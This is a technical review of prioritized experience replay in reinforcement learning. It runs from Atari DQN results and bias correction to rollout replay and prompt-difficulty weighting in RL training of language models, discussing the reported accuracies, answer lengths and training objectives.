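Schaul and colleagues tested prioritized replay on Atari video games, with scores scaled so that random play gets 0% and a human player gets 100%. Adding rank-based priorities to DQN raised the score in 41 of 49 games and the median from 48% to 106%. Adding proportional priorities to Double DQN, a version of DQN less prone to overestimating values, raised the score in 42 of 57 games and the median from 111% to 128%. Measured by the median over games, the prioritized version matched Double DQN's best scores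 after 38% of the training time.

Results varied widely between games. With proportional priorities, Double DQN's score rose from 191% to 693% on Space Invaders but fell from 77% to 58% on Surround. Each of these scores comes from one training run, so the medians are more informative than any single game's score.

On a few games, Schaul and colleagues found that full correction slowed early learning compared with no correction, but it reduced the risk of settling too early on a poor policy and sometimes gave better final results. Full correction also did better on average than uniform sampling. This advantage probably comes from the smaller, more frequent steps, because full correction removes the effect of the priorities on the average update, apart from the effect of rescaling the weights.

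Leaving the bias in can help if the stored data already have the wrong proportions. In a preliminary experiment, Schaul and colleagues removed 99% of the training images of the digits 0 to 4 and tested on all ten digits equally. Uncorrected prioritized sampling did almost as well as multiplying the rare digits' loss by 100, even though it used no information about the imbalance. The network's errors on rare digits shrank more slowly, so prioritized sampling kept drawing those digits.

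### Why the solution changes

Schaul and colleagues point out that prioritization changes "the solution that the estimates will converge to", even if the policy stays fixed. *Correcting Within-Group Self-Selection Bias in Prioritized Replay* (Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof, 2026) illustrates this with a two-action task. The safe action always gives a reward of 2. The risky action gives 100 with probability 1% and otherwise nothing, so its average reward is 1 and the safe action is better.

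Suppose the agent has correctly estimated the risky action's value as 1. A payout of 100 then has a TD error of 99, and a payout of zero has an error of −1. With $\alpha=1$ and no correction, the program draws each large payout 99 times as often as each zero. Large payouts are 1% of the stored outcomes but make up half of the draws, so the average reward in the training data is 50 instead of 1, and training pushes the correct estimate upward. A larger network wouldn't help, because both outcomes follow the same state and action and therefore share a single estimate.

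Where the estimate settles depends on the loss, and the equivalence that Fujimoto and colleagues proved makes it possible to work this out. Under squared error, $\tfrac12\delta^2$, each item pushes its estimate by $\delta$. Under absolute error, $|\delta|$, it pushes by $\operatorname{sign}(\delta)$, which is +1 or −1 whatever the size of the error. If the program uses absolute error and draws items in proportion to $|\delta|$, the average push is

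$$\sum_i\frac{|\delta_i|}{\sum_j|\delta_j|}\operatorname{sign}(\delta_i)=\frac{\sum_i\delta_i}{\sum_j|\delta_j|}=\frac{N}{\sum_j|\delta_j|}\cdot\frac1N\sum_i\delta_i.$$

The last factor is the average gradient of squared error under uniform sampling, and the factor before it is positive, so the two methods have the same expected gradient direction. For a neural network, each term also contains the gradient of $Q$, but this doesn't affect the argument.

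For example, suppose the errors for one estimate are 3, −1 and −1. With uniform sampling, squared error gives an average update of $(3-1-1)/3=1/3$, while absolute error gives $(1-1-1)/3=-1/3$, in the opposite direction. If the first item is instead sampled with probability 3/5 and the others with probability 1/5 each, the average update for absolute error becomes $3/5-1/5-1/5=1/5$, which is positive again. Absolute error with uniform sampling leads to the median of the targets. Sampling in proportion to the size of the error changes this to the mean, which is what a value function should estimate.

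Squared error already leads to the mean, so adding priorities overshoots. Multiplying the draw rate, the correction and the push gives

$$|\delta|^{\alpha}\cdot|\delta|^{-\alpha\beta}\cdot\operatorname{sign}(\delta)|\delta|=\operatorname{sign}(\delta)|\delta|^{1+\alpha-\alpha\beta}.$$

With squared error, prioritized replay gives the same expected gradient, up to a constant factor, as uniform sampling with a loss proportional to $|\delta|^k$, where $k=2+\alpha-\alpha\beta$. The derivation assumes that stored priorities match the current errors and ignores the constant $\epsilon$. For any $\alpha$ above 0, $k$ exceeds 2 until $\beta$ reaches 1, which gives outliers more influence than they have under squared error with uniform sampling.

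In the two-action task, the estimate $q$ of the risky action settles where the upward and downward pushes balance:

$$0.01\,(100-q)^{k-1}=0.99\,q^{k-1},\qquad q=\frac{100}{1+99^{1/(k-1)}}.$$

With $k=2$ this gives the correct value of 1. With $\alpha=1$ and no correction, $k=3$ and the estimate settles at 9.1. Schaul and colleagues' starting values, $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.4$, give $k=2.36$ and an estimate of 3.3, so the agent would prefer the risky action. The estimate falls below 2 only when $\beta$ passes about 0.7, halfway through their schedule.

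The experiments by Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof fit this calculation. With $\beta$ rising from 0.4 toward 1, the agent eventually learned to choose the safe action, but its average return over training was 1.59, compared with 1.97 under uniform sampling. With $\beta$ fixed at 0.4, the average return was 0.95 lower than with a version of prioritized replay that removes the bias. Since the two actions differ in average return by only 1, the agent must have preferred the risky action for nearly all of training. Fixing $\beta$ at 1 eliminated the difference between the two versions.

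### Keeping the priorities but not the bias

The unbiased version in that comparison first draws a transition by priority, then trains on a randomly chosen stored transition with the same state and action. The agent still gets extra practice in surprising situations, but sees each situation's outcomes in the same proportions as in the buffer. SAMPLR, the method for training on icy racetracks, separates situations from outcomes in a similar way.

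Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof tested their method on simplified Atari games after adding rare penalties to the training rewards. They subtracted 30 from 2% of positive rewards and added about 0.6 to the rest, which left the average reward unchanged. Because the same screen rarely appears twice, they used a separate neural network to group similar screens. The table gives average scores over training, measured in the unmodified games.

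| Game | Even drawing | Prioritized | Priority between groups, even drawing within them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 22.1 | 6.7 | 22.8 |
| Breakout | 13.7 | 14.7 | 14.6 |
| Freeway | 49.1 | 1.8 | 38.6 |
| Seaquest | 26.7 | 2.1 | 25.1 |
| Space Invaders | 73.9 | 19.6 | 75.6 |

Ordinary prioritization did far worse in four of the five games. The new method recovered most of the loss, but it had no clear advantage over uniform sampling and did worse in Freeway. The test was severe, since it used artificial penalties, squared error, and learning rates chosen on the unmodified games, but it shows how badly prioritization can do with rare, extreme rewards that carry no useful information.

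The original Atari experiments were much less prone to this problem because Schaul and colleagues limited both rewards and TD errors to between −1 and 1. DQN agents also commonly use the Huber loss, which is squared error for errors up to 1 and grows linearly beyond that. With prioritization, the effective loss for large errors then has a power of $1+\alpha-\alpha\beta$, which is at most 2 for $\alpha$ up to 1. Fujimoto and colleagues removed the remaining bias by treating all errors below 1 as equal when setting priorities. Their method needs no correction weights and beat the original in 9 of 10 Atari games.

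In the same games, they also tried sampling evenly with a loss that has the same average gradient as their improved method. This did worse than the original prioritized replay in 6 of 10 games, so uneven sampling itself seems to help on Atari. It seemed to add nothing on simulated robots. In the hardest task, teaching a humanoid to walk, the agent scored about 6,440 with even sampling alone and 5,630 with ordinary prioritized replay. The improved method scored 7,860 and the matching loss with even sampling scored 8,270, a difference within the margin of error.

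### Actor-critic methods

The agent in those robot tests used an actor-critic method, which trains two networks. The critic estimates values, and the actor learns to choose actions that the critic values highly. In *Actor Prioritized Experience Replay*, Saglam, Mutlu and colleagues (2022) argue that high-error transitions are a poor choice for training the actor. A large TD error can mean that the critic's value for the current or next state is badly wrong. Since the actor's gradient depends on that value, the actor would learn most from the critic's worst estimates. The paper proves only that such transitions can exist. A large TD error can also come from a random reward, even if the critic is accurate.

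They describe prioritized replay as usually harmful in these methods, but their results are less clear. With TD3, an actor-critic method, prioritized replay scored higher than uniform sampling in three of eight tasks and lower in the other five. The confidence intervals overlapped in every task except Swimmer, where prioritized replay was better.

Their remedy trains the critic on high-error transitions and the actor on low-error ones, but half of each batch is sampled uniformly and shared by both. It also includes Fujimoto and colleagues' changes to the priorities and loss. On the HalfCheetah running task, it raised TD3's score from about 7,800 with uniform sampling to 11,200, but without those changes to the prioritized half of the batch, the score was only 4,600. Those changes alone reached 10,100, so most of the gain on this task came from them rather than from giving the actor different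 data.

### Comparisons with even drawing

In *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization*, Panahi, Patterson and colleagues (2024) studied when prioritized replay helps. They used a chain of 50 states with a single reward at the far end, where passing value backward efficiently should matter most. All the prioritized methods beat uniform sampling when the agent only had to estimate the values of a fixed random policy and stored them in a table.

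With a neural network, the simplest prioritized method's error spiked early in training. Panahi and colleagues suggest that repeated training on the rewarded step also raised the values of nearby states, which increased their errors, so the program drew them more often and the overestimation spread. Computing the targets with an older copy of the network, updated only occasionally, reduced the spike.

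The advantage also disappeared when the agent had to learn which actions to take. On four standard control tasks, with 100 runs per method, none of the prioritized methods beat uniform sampling. Recomputing every priority every ten steps didn't help the neural networks, so outdated priorities are probably not the main cause. Noise probably isn't either, since priorities based on an estimate of the average error, which smooths out random rewards, also failed to beat uniform sampling. In a small test on CartPole, the task of balancing a pole on a cart, *DQN Performance with Epsilon Greedy Policies and Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) found that prioritized replay needed fewer episodes but gave no better final accuracy. Prioritized replay took about two minutes to run, compared with 20 seconds for uniform sampling.

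Other recent results favour priorities. *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) reports a success rate of 76% with TD-error priorities and 20% with uniform sampling on DoorKey, a grid-world puzzle. On Scene-5, a second task that used an actor-critic method, the rates were 62% and 44%. Each figure comes from five runs. Priorities from a vision-language model did better than TD-error priorities on both tasks, at 100% and 88%. Fujimoto and colleagues suggest that priorities help most when rewards are rare or far off. That could explain much of the Atari evidence, but the 50-state chain also has a rare and distant reward, and priorities didn't help the agent choose better actions there.

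### What carries over to policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods such as GRPO adjust action probabilities directly and do not need to learn a value function. The formula for effective weights still applies to them, and sampling examples unevenly is still equivalent to reweighting the loss, but other parts of the theory depend on value learning.

The result about outliers assumes that the loss is a power of a prediction error. If we instead sample items in proportion to $|A|^\alpha$, where $A$ is the advantage, multiplying the sampling probability, the importance weight and the policy gradient gives each item an expected update proportional to $\operatorname{sign}(A)|A|^{1+\alpha-\alpha\beta}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$. Large advantages still gain influence, but they change which actions become more likely instead of distorting an estimated mean.

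Replaying an item tends to lower a priority based on TD error, because TD error partly measures what the network has yet to learn. But training on an action doesn't change its reward, so a stored advantage stays high unless the program recomputes it against a new baseline or lowers the priority by some other rule.

Value learning also differs from GRPO because it bootstraps, updating each state's value estimate from the estimates of later states. Prioritizing updates can pass value backward through a chain of states more efficiently, but it can also spread overestimates along that chain. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, based on the reward for the whole answer, so it has no chain of estimates for priorities to affect. The argument about misleading critics likewise applies only to policy gradients that use a learned critic.

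The correction weight $w_i$ is enough for Q-learning because its one-step targets remain valid whichever policy chose the action. Policy-gradient training on old data also needs the ratio of the action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one.

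## What changes when language-model answers are replayed by priority?

Generating answers (rollouts) can take around 80% of the time in reinforcement learning for language models, according to *ReFlow* (Tian, Su and colleagues, 2026). Training on each rollout several times would spread that time over more updates, but reuse can also do harm. When Tian and colleagues filled a fixed fraction of each batch with rollouts from the previous step, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters learned mathematics more slowly and ended up less accurate. Other researchers choose more carefully which rollouts to reuse, and their choices can affect how a model answers as well as how often it is right. The evidence comes from automatically scored tasks, mostly mathematics, not from human preferences.

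### Why stored priorities go stale

Unlike a transition's TD error, which is refreshed when the transition is replayed, a rollout's stored advantage does not change with replay. It reflects how often the policy solved the problem when it generated that group of rollouts. Suppose one rollout in eight was correct and received an advantage of 2.65. The buffer keeps that value even as the policy improves. But a correct answer should have an advantage of 1 once the policy solves the problem half the time, and only 0.38 once it succeeds seven times in eight. Measuring the current success rate would require generating a new group, which replay is meant to avoid.

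Stored answers also go out of date quickly. In *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out that a single update to a model with billions of parameters can shift its output substantially, and a token's probability can change drastically within a few updates. Training on an old answer may then reinforce or suppress text the current model would hardly ever write.

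### Priority by size of advantage

Yoo and colleagues use a ten-step age limit to deal with ageing. At each step, their program generates eight rollouts for each of 256 problems and discards any group of eight whose rewards are all equal. It then adds old rollouts from the buffer, half as many as the fresh ones that remain, and trains on all of them. Afterwards it stores the fresh rollouts in the buffer.

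A rollout's priority is the size of its advantage when the policy generated it, and the exponent $\alpha$ is 0.5. The buffer holds individual rollouts, whereas most earlier replay systems for GRPO stored whole groups and so couldn't single out one unusual answer.

In a group with one correct answer in eight, the correct answer has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one has −0.38, which is one-seventh the size. With $\alpha=0.5$, the program draws answers in proportion to the square root of the advantage's size, so it draws the correct answer $\sqrt7\approx2.65$ times as often as each wrong one.

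This upsets GRPO's normal balance. In a fresh group, the upward push on the correct answer (2.65) equals the total downward push on the seven wrong ones (7 × 0.38). Among replayed rollouts from the same group, the upward push is on average 2.65 times the total downward push. If every stored group looked like this one, the program would train on the correct answer about 2.1 times in all (once fresh and 1.1 times from the buffer) and on each wrong answer about 1.4 times.

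In a group with seven correct answers out of eight, the imbalance is reversed, and the program mainly suppresses the one wrong answer. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model produced such groups on only 0.2% of problems, while it got exactly one answer right on 19%. The rare answer was therefore correct in 99% of the groups with the highest priorities.

Yoo and colleagues deliberately leave the uneven sampling uncorrected. They tested uniform sampling as a stand-in for full correction, but did not test prioritized sampling with the correction applied. In the Atari experiments, prioritized sampling with full correction did better than uniform sampling, so the two might differ here as well.

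The rule would be riskier with a learned reward model. In a group of eight, no advantage can exceed $\sqrt7$, and a rollout reaches that maximum when the other seven scores are equal and its own differs. An answer that the reward model scored far too high would come close to the maximum, and the program would keep replaying it until it reached the age limit.

### Effects on accuracy

The table gives average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks and three training runs. The two middle columns show methods that stored each group of rollouts as a unit and drew the whole batch from a pool of fresh and old rollouts. One method drew all groups with equal probability, and the other favoured groups with an even split of right and wrong answers.

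| Parameters | No replay | Pool, even drawing | Pool, favouring split groups | Advantage priority, fresh rollouts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 11.2% | 11.3% | 11.4% | 11.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 15.9% | 15.8% | 15.8% | 16.5% |
| 4 billion | 27.8% | 26.9% | 26.0% | 29.4% |

The largest model gained the most accuracy, 1.7 percentage points, but this gain is the least certain. The standard deviation of its accuracy between runs was 2.3 points with replay and 1.0 without. The smaller models gained only 0.6 points, but their standard deviations were 0.25 points or less. In the largest model, the share of problems solved at least once in 8 or 16 attempts rose more than accuracy did, from 42% to 49%.

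To see which parts of the method mattered, Yoo and colleagues changed one at a time, with a single run per setting. These are the results for different age limits in the 1.7-billion-parameter model:

| Age limit (steps) | Accuracy | Problems solved at least once | Mean answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 15.8% | 27.6% | 2,174 |
| 1 | 16.5% | 29.6% | 1,940 |
| 10 | 16.6% | 32.4% | 1,938 |
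| 30 | 16.0% | 27.3% | 1,805 |
| 60 | 15.3% | 26.7% | 1,745 |

With an age limit of 60 steps, the model did worse than without replay. Clipping did little to reduce the influence of old rollouts, since it affected fewer than 1% of their importance ratios even at that limit. Answers also became shorter as the limit rose. Uniform sampling showed the same trend, with answer length falling from 2,584 tokens at a limit of 1 to 1,698 at a limit of 30. The age limit may therefore affect length indirectly, but each setting was run only once, so the differences could be due to chance.

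Keeping all the fresh rollouts mattered most in the largest model. That model's accuracy was 23.5% when the program used advantage priorities but drew the whole batch from a mixed pool, compared with 26.7% in the matching run without replay. In the smallest model, accuracy differed by only 0.3 points between keeping all the fresh rollouts and drawing the whole batch from the mixed pool.

The priorities had a smaller effect on accuracy. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, adding evenly drawn old rollouts to the fresh ones raised accuracy from 15.8% to 16.2%, and drawing them by advantage instead raised it to 16.6%. Priorities had a larger effect on the share of problems solved at least once, raising it from 29.0% with even drawing to 32.4%.

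Half a point is weak evidence, though. Doubling the number of replayed rollouts and raising $\alpha$ to 1 each lowered accuracy to 16.0%, but doing both gave 16.5%. That pattern is hard to explain except as variation between runs.

Replay also adds training work, so Yoo and colleagues compared the 4-billion-parameter runs at equal training compute. The model trained with replay scored 0.75 points higher on the four contest benchmarks, although it had seen only 86% as many training problems. They didn't test whether spending the extra compute on new rollouts and keeping only the informative groups would work as well.

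In a single run, an 8-billion-parameter model showed no real gain, scoring 29.97% with replay and 29.84% without. That run used a smaller batch, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. The researchers conjecture that the stronger model had fewer rare successes for the method to exploit. Before training, it got four to seven of eight answers right on 22% of problems, compared with 10% for the 4-billion-parameter model.

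### Longer correct answers, shorter wrong ones

Replay changed the lengths of right and wrong answers in opposite directions. The table gives mean lengths in tokens across all five benchmarks. Yoo and colleagues calculated the ratio of correct-answer length to wrong-answer length within each run before averaging, so the last column can't be calculated exactly from the others.

| Parameters | Correct, no replay | Correct, replay | Wrong, no replay | Wrong, replay | Rise in ratio |
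|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 526 | 661 | 3,820 | 3,631 | 34% |
| 1.7 billion | 507 | 555 | 2,262 | 2,009 | 23% |
| 4 billion | 1,047 | 1,110 | 8,844 | 7,546 | 25% |

In the smallest model, most of the change came from longer correct answers. In the other two, more than half came from shorter wrong ones.

The researchers conjecture that replay suppresses rare failures on easy problems, as well as reinforcing long, rare correct answers. They didn't test the two effects separately. The suppression can't have been strong early in training, when lone failures were scarce.

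Some of the rise in correct-answer length may come from solving more contest problems, which take longer answers, rather than from a change of style. The benchmark scores imply that with replay, the 4-billion-parameter model gave about 35 more correct answers to contest problems, out of roughly 3,700 correct answers in total. If those 35 were each 4,000 tokens longer than average, they would raise the mean by about 38 tokens, more than half of the observed 63. They would explain little of the 1,300-token fall in the length of wrong answers. Comparing lengths on problems that both models solve would help to settle the question.

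### Letting priorities fade

Ma and colleagues let priorities fade gradually. Their method, FreshPER, sets the priority of rollout $i$ to

$$p_i=(|r_i|+\epsilon)\,e^{-\Delta_i/\tau},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward, $\epsilon$ is a small constant and $\Delta_i$ is the rollout's age in gradient steps. The constant $\tau$ sets how fast priorities fade, with a half-life of about $0.69\,\tau$.

They base the exponential form on effective sample size. The importance weights $w=\pi/\mu$ average 1 over rollouts from the old policy $\mu$, so for $n$ rollouts the effective sample size is about $n/\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2]$. The average in the denominator satisfies

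$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[w^2]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[w]\ \ge\ e^{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log w]}=e^{D},$$

where $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. The effective sample size is therefore at most $n\,e^{-D}$. If $D$ grows in proportion to the number of updates, this limit shrinks exponentially with age. That last step is an assumption, and the result is only an upper limit, so old rollouts may lose their value faster than the formula implies.

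The experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The tasks included answering questions with a search engine (NQ Search), competition mathematics (AIME), a box-pushing puzzle (Sokoban, scored from −1 to 3), crossing a slippery grid (FrozenLake) and geometry questions with diagrams (GeoQA). The table gives each run's best score at any point in training.

| Task | No replay | Priorities without fading | FreshPER |
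|---|---|---|---|
| NQ Search | 0.508 | 0.336 | 0.742 |
| AIME | 0.205 | 0.168 | 0.242 |
| Sokoban, simple | 0.493 | −0.907 | 2.304 |
| Sokoban, hard | −0.842 | −0.847 | −0.512 |
| FrozenLake, text | 0.297 | 0.281 | 0.305 |
| FrozenLake, images | 0.270 | 0.250 | 0.630 |
| GeoQA | 0.475 | 0.447 | 0.481 |

By peak score, FreshPER came first on every task, and priorities without fading came last. However, peak scores overstate how well fluctuating runs perform and hide any later decline. On several tasks, training without replay peaked early and then got worse. Every setting used the same single random seed. The replay runs also made two extra updates on old rollouts for each update on fresh ones, so they trained about three times as much per new rollout.

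A more serious problem is that the two replay methods in the table differ in importance weighting as well as fading. According to the paper's list of settings, the runs without fading used importance weights to correct partly for the uneven draws ($\beta=0.4$), while the default FreshPER runs used none.

Ma and colleagues tested these weights on one task, the text version of FrozenLake. With $\tau=500$, adding them raised the peak score from 0.266 to 0.281. Priorities without fading, used with the same weights, also peaked at 0.281, so fading made no difference to the peak in the one matched comparison. The weights seemed to help with stability, since only the run that combined them with fading ended training at its peak score. Small differences on this task mean little, because the paper reports a score of 0.305 for FreshPER in its main comparison and 0.266 in this test, apparently with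 the same $\tau$.

The simple Sokoban puzzle gives better evidence for fading. FreshPER's peak there was 2.30 with $\tau=500$, 1.50 with $\tau=1000$ and −0.90 with $\tau=1500$, which is about as bad as with no fading. None of these runs used the weights, so the weights can't explain the differences. On FrozenLake, the peaks for the same values of $\tau$ were 0.266, 0.336 and 0.328, so the best $\tau$ depends on the task.

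The large effect of $\tau$ on Sokoban is puzzling. A rollout's chance of being drawn depends on its priority raised to the power 0.6, so with $\tau=500$ it takes 578 steps to fall to half that of a new rollout with the same reward. The Sokoban runs lasted only 400 steps. If age is measured in those same steps, even the oldest rollouts were at least 62% as likely to be drawn as new ones with the same reward when $\tau=500$, and at least 85% as likely when $\tau=1500$. That difference seems too small to explain why one setting succeeded and the other failed completely. Old rollouts would fade faster if age is instead measured in gradient steps and each training step contains several. Runs with more random seeds would show whether the result is reliable.

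A stored answer's age is only a rough guide to how far the policy has moved since the answer was generated. *Headroom-Drift Replay* (2026) describes a method that measures this drift directly and excludes stored groups of answers when the policy has moved too far from them. In one run, the groups it used had a mean staleness of 2.67, lower than the buffer's average.

### An evenly drawn buffer

In *Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay*, Arnal, Cabannes and colleagues (2026) studied how much reuse of rollouts is worthwhile when generating them takes a lot of compute. Their basic method keeps a fixed number of recent rollouts and samples from them uniformly. It is a useful baseline for prioritised replay because it uses no priorities, so any change in behaviour comes from reuse and staleness.

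More reuse makes each update cheaper but gives the model older and less varied data. *RL Experience Replay* (2026), a set of blog notes on the paper, gives the paper's formula for the best average number of times to train on each rollout:

$$y^*=\sqrt{\frac{c}{\kappa+1/h}}.$$

Here $c$ is the compute needed to generate a rollout divided by the compute needed to train on it, and $h$ is the buffer's size divided by the number of rollouts generated per update. $\kappa$ measures how correlated the errors from different stored rollouts are. If generation takes 80% of the compute when each rollout is used once, $c$ is 4. With $h=10$ and $\kappa=0.1$, the best amount of reuse is about 4.5 times per rollout. With $\kappa=1$ it falls to 1.9, because correlated rollouts add less information. A separate term for the noise from old data limits how large the buffer should be. The formula describes how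 fast training converges for a given compute budget, but not which of several equally good policies it reaches.

In mathematics experiments with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the buffer reduced the compute used for generation by up to 40% without lowering accuracy, according to the blog notes. Training without a buffer often peaked and then collapsed, and replay delayed or prevented the collapse.

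Arnal and colleagues also report that replay preserved the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over different outputs. Reinforcement learning tends to reduce entropy, which makes repeated attempts at a problem more alike. Consistent with the preserved entropy, the blog notes report that replay improved the chance of solving a problem at least once in several attempts more than it improved single-attempt accuracy. *Headroom-Drift Replay* reports a similar result for selective replay. The run with replay reached a given score sooner but entered the low-entropy phase later.

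These measures concern variety rather than style. A model could find more ways to solve problems while writing every solution at the same length and in the same tone. Yoo and colleagues saw a similar gain over repeated attempts, but they did not run a human study of answer quality.

### Replaying mainly correct answers

Many replay methods favour correct answers. FreshPER does so indirectly when rewards are 1 for success and 0 for failure, because a failure's priority is then only $\epsilon$. Unlike the advantage, this priority doesn't depend on how hard the problem was. Easy problems yield more successes, so they supply more of the replayed answers.

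Whether correct-only replay makes answers more or less varied depends on which policy filled the buffer. Suppose a problem has two valid styles of solution, and the program trains on stored solutions with equal positive advantages and no importance weights. If the policy chooses between styles by turning scores into probabilities with a softmax, the average push on a style's score is proportional to

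$$\text{its share of the buffer}-\text{its share of the policy's current answers}.$$

Suppose the policy now uses one style in only 10% of its answers, but the style makes up 30% of the buffer because the policy used it more often earlier. The push is 0.30 − 0.10 = +0.2, so replay helps keep the style in use. Now suppose an older, fully trained policy filled the buffer and used the style 1% of the time, while a new policy uses it 30% of the time. The push is 0.01 − 0.30 = −0.29, so replay pushes the new policy away from a good style. Full importance weights would remove the push in both cases by restoring the current policy's mix of styles.

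*DyJR* (2026) uses a buffer of only correct answers to preserve variety, keeping each for at most eight steps. Because early training can quickly narrow the range of answers, the method aims to store 20% of new rollouts for the first 20 steps and 5% afterwards. Yang and colleagues describe another method, RRL, which uses a value model to find promising partial answers from early in training and replays them as the policy explores less.

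Replay can also use answers from a policy that has finished training. In *RLEP*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model for 400 steps. They then generated 64 answers to each question and kept the correct ones if there were at least two. Next, they restarted training from the original model. For each question, they combined 16 new rollouts with 2 stored correct answers and calculated advantages over all 18.

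The stored answers have the most influence on problems that the new model can't yet solve. If all 16 new rollouts are wrong, the model learns nothing from the group under ordinary GRPO. Adding the two stored answers gives each of them an advantage of 2.83 and each new rollout an advantage of −0.35, so all the positive advantage goes to two solutions generated by the earlier policy. If half of the 16 new rollouts are already right, adding the stored answers lowers a correct answer's advantage only from 1 to 0.89, and the new correct answers outnumber the stored ones by four to one.

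Peak accuracy rose from 38.2% to 39.9% on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest and from 19.8% to 22.3% on AIME 2025. Accuracy on a third contest, AMC 2023, rose from 77.0% to 82.2%. On AIME 2024, the new run matched the earlier method's peak by step 135 instead of step 380. That comparison leaves out the first training run and the 64 answers generated per question, so the saving applies only to a developer who already has a trained model to draw on. Zhang and colleagues present the stored answers as a way to avoid fruitless exploration, but training on those answers may also pass on the earlier policy's tendencies.

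*ExGRPO* (Zhan et al., 2026) selects stored answers by entropy as well as correctness. Across five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, this method scored an average of 3.5 points higher than on-policy training on mathematical benchmarks and 7.6 points higher on general ones. It also stabilised training in cases where on-policy methods failed. Entropy reflects how predictable an answer's wording was to the model, so selecting by it may favour some ways of writing over others among equally correct answers.

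*Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) warns that drawing only high-reward answers can lead to mode collapse, in which the policy keeps producing a few kinds of answer. Its program switches at random between favouring recent answers and selecting by reward. When selecting by reward, it sometimes draws high-reward and low-reward answers equally often. In *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues define the advantage as $r-V$. The developer chooses the baseline $V$ to adjust the emphasis on success. With rewards of 1 and 0, $V=0.5$ gives successes and failures equal and opposite advantages. At $V=0$, failures have no effect, and the method becomes ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers.

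Old failures seem to teach little, which is one reason to leave them out of the replay buffer. *RL Experience Replay* notes that stale data adds the most harmful noise when the answers are wrong, and that reserving part of the buffer for correct answers made learning more efficient. Zhang and colleagues saw no measurable improvement when they added failed answers to their buffer. They suggest that mistakes vary so much between models and stages of training that suppressing old ones does little for the current policy. *Turning Failures into Value* also found random failures ineffective. Its method instead selects failures that resemble correct solutions and in which the model had moderate confidence, on the view that near misses teach more than arbitrary mistakes.

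## How does choosing prompts by difficulty change the training goal?

Developers use replay rules to select among answers the policy has already written. They can also choose which prompts it works on next, usually by how often it has solved them before. Let $p$ be a prompt's pass rate, the chance that the policy answers it correctly. The usual training goal is the average pass rate, in which a gain of one percentage point counts equally on every prompt. Weighting prompts by difficulty replaces this goal with the average of some other function, $h(p)$, and training may then lower the pass rate on one kind of prompt in return for a smaller gain on another. The argument assumes that every answer is either right or wrong, and nearly all the evidence comes from mathematics.

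### From answer weights to a goal

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, worked out which $h$ several common algorithms maximise. The derivation starts from the direction that makes a correct answer more likely. Averaged over the policy's correct answers, that direction is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\,\big|\,y\text{ correct}\big]=\frac1p\sum_{y\text{ correct}}\nabla\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\nabla p}{p}.$$

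For wrong answers the average is $-\nabla p/(1-p)$, because probabilities sum to one. If training multiplies the gradient of each correct answer by $b$ and of each wrong one by $a$, the average update is

$$p\,b\,\frac{\nabla p}{p}-(1-p)\,a\,\frac{\nabla p}{1-p}=(b-a)\,\nabla p.$$

Only the gap $b-a$ matters. When the gap depends on the pass rate $p$, it weights each prompt, and by the chain rule the update follows the gradient of $h(p)$, where $h'(p)=b-a$.

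A plain policy gradient with rewards of 1 and 0 has a gap of 1, so $h(p)=p$. Rejection sampling generates several answers, keeps the correct ones and averages their gradients. A fraction $p$ of the answers survives, so each survivor counts $1/p$ times as much, and $h(p)=\log p$. GRPO subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, which for right-or-wrong rewards is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Its gap is therefore

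$$\frac{(1-p)-(-p)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad h(p)=2\arcsin\sqrt p.$$

The table gives the resulting prompt weights. The rows for eight answers follow from Davis and Recht's exact formulas for small groups.

| Method | $h(p)$ | Weight at p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | $p$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejection sampling, many answers | $\log p$ | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |
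| Rejection sampling, 8 answers | close to $\log p$ | 5.7 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| GRPO, large groups | $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ | 3.3 | 2 | 3.3 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | close to $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ | 2.3 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

Suppose an update raises the pass rate on one prompt from 10% to 11% and lowers it on another from 50% to 48.8%. The average pass rate falls, so the plain policy gradient pushes the model away from this update, but GRPO and rejection sampling both push the model towards it.

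Small groups moderate the weights because a group of answers to a hard prompt often contains no correct one to reinforce. With groups of eight, GRPO's weight on nearly impossible prompts approaches $\sqrt7\approx2.65$ instead of growing without limit.

### Difficulty bias from the standard deviation

GRPO gives extra weight to very easy and very hard prompts, which is known as difficulty bias, but it learns most from prompts with an even split of right and wrong answers. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show how these can both be true. The weight $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ applies to a gain in the pass rate $p$, but pass rates near 0 or 1 are hard to move. In a simple model where one adjustable number sets a prompt's log-odds of success, the slope of $p$ with respect to that number is $p(1-p)$. Multiplying the weight by the slope gives an update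 of size $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.3 at a 10% pass rate and 0.5 at 50%. Without the division by the standard deviation, the sizes would be 0.09 and 0.25. Even splits produce the largest updates either way, but the division makes the ratio between these updates smaller.

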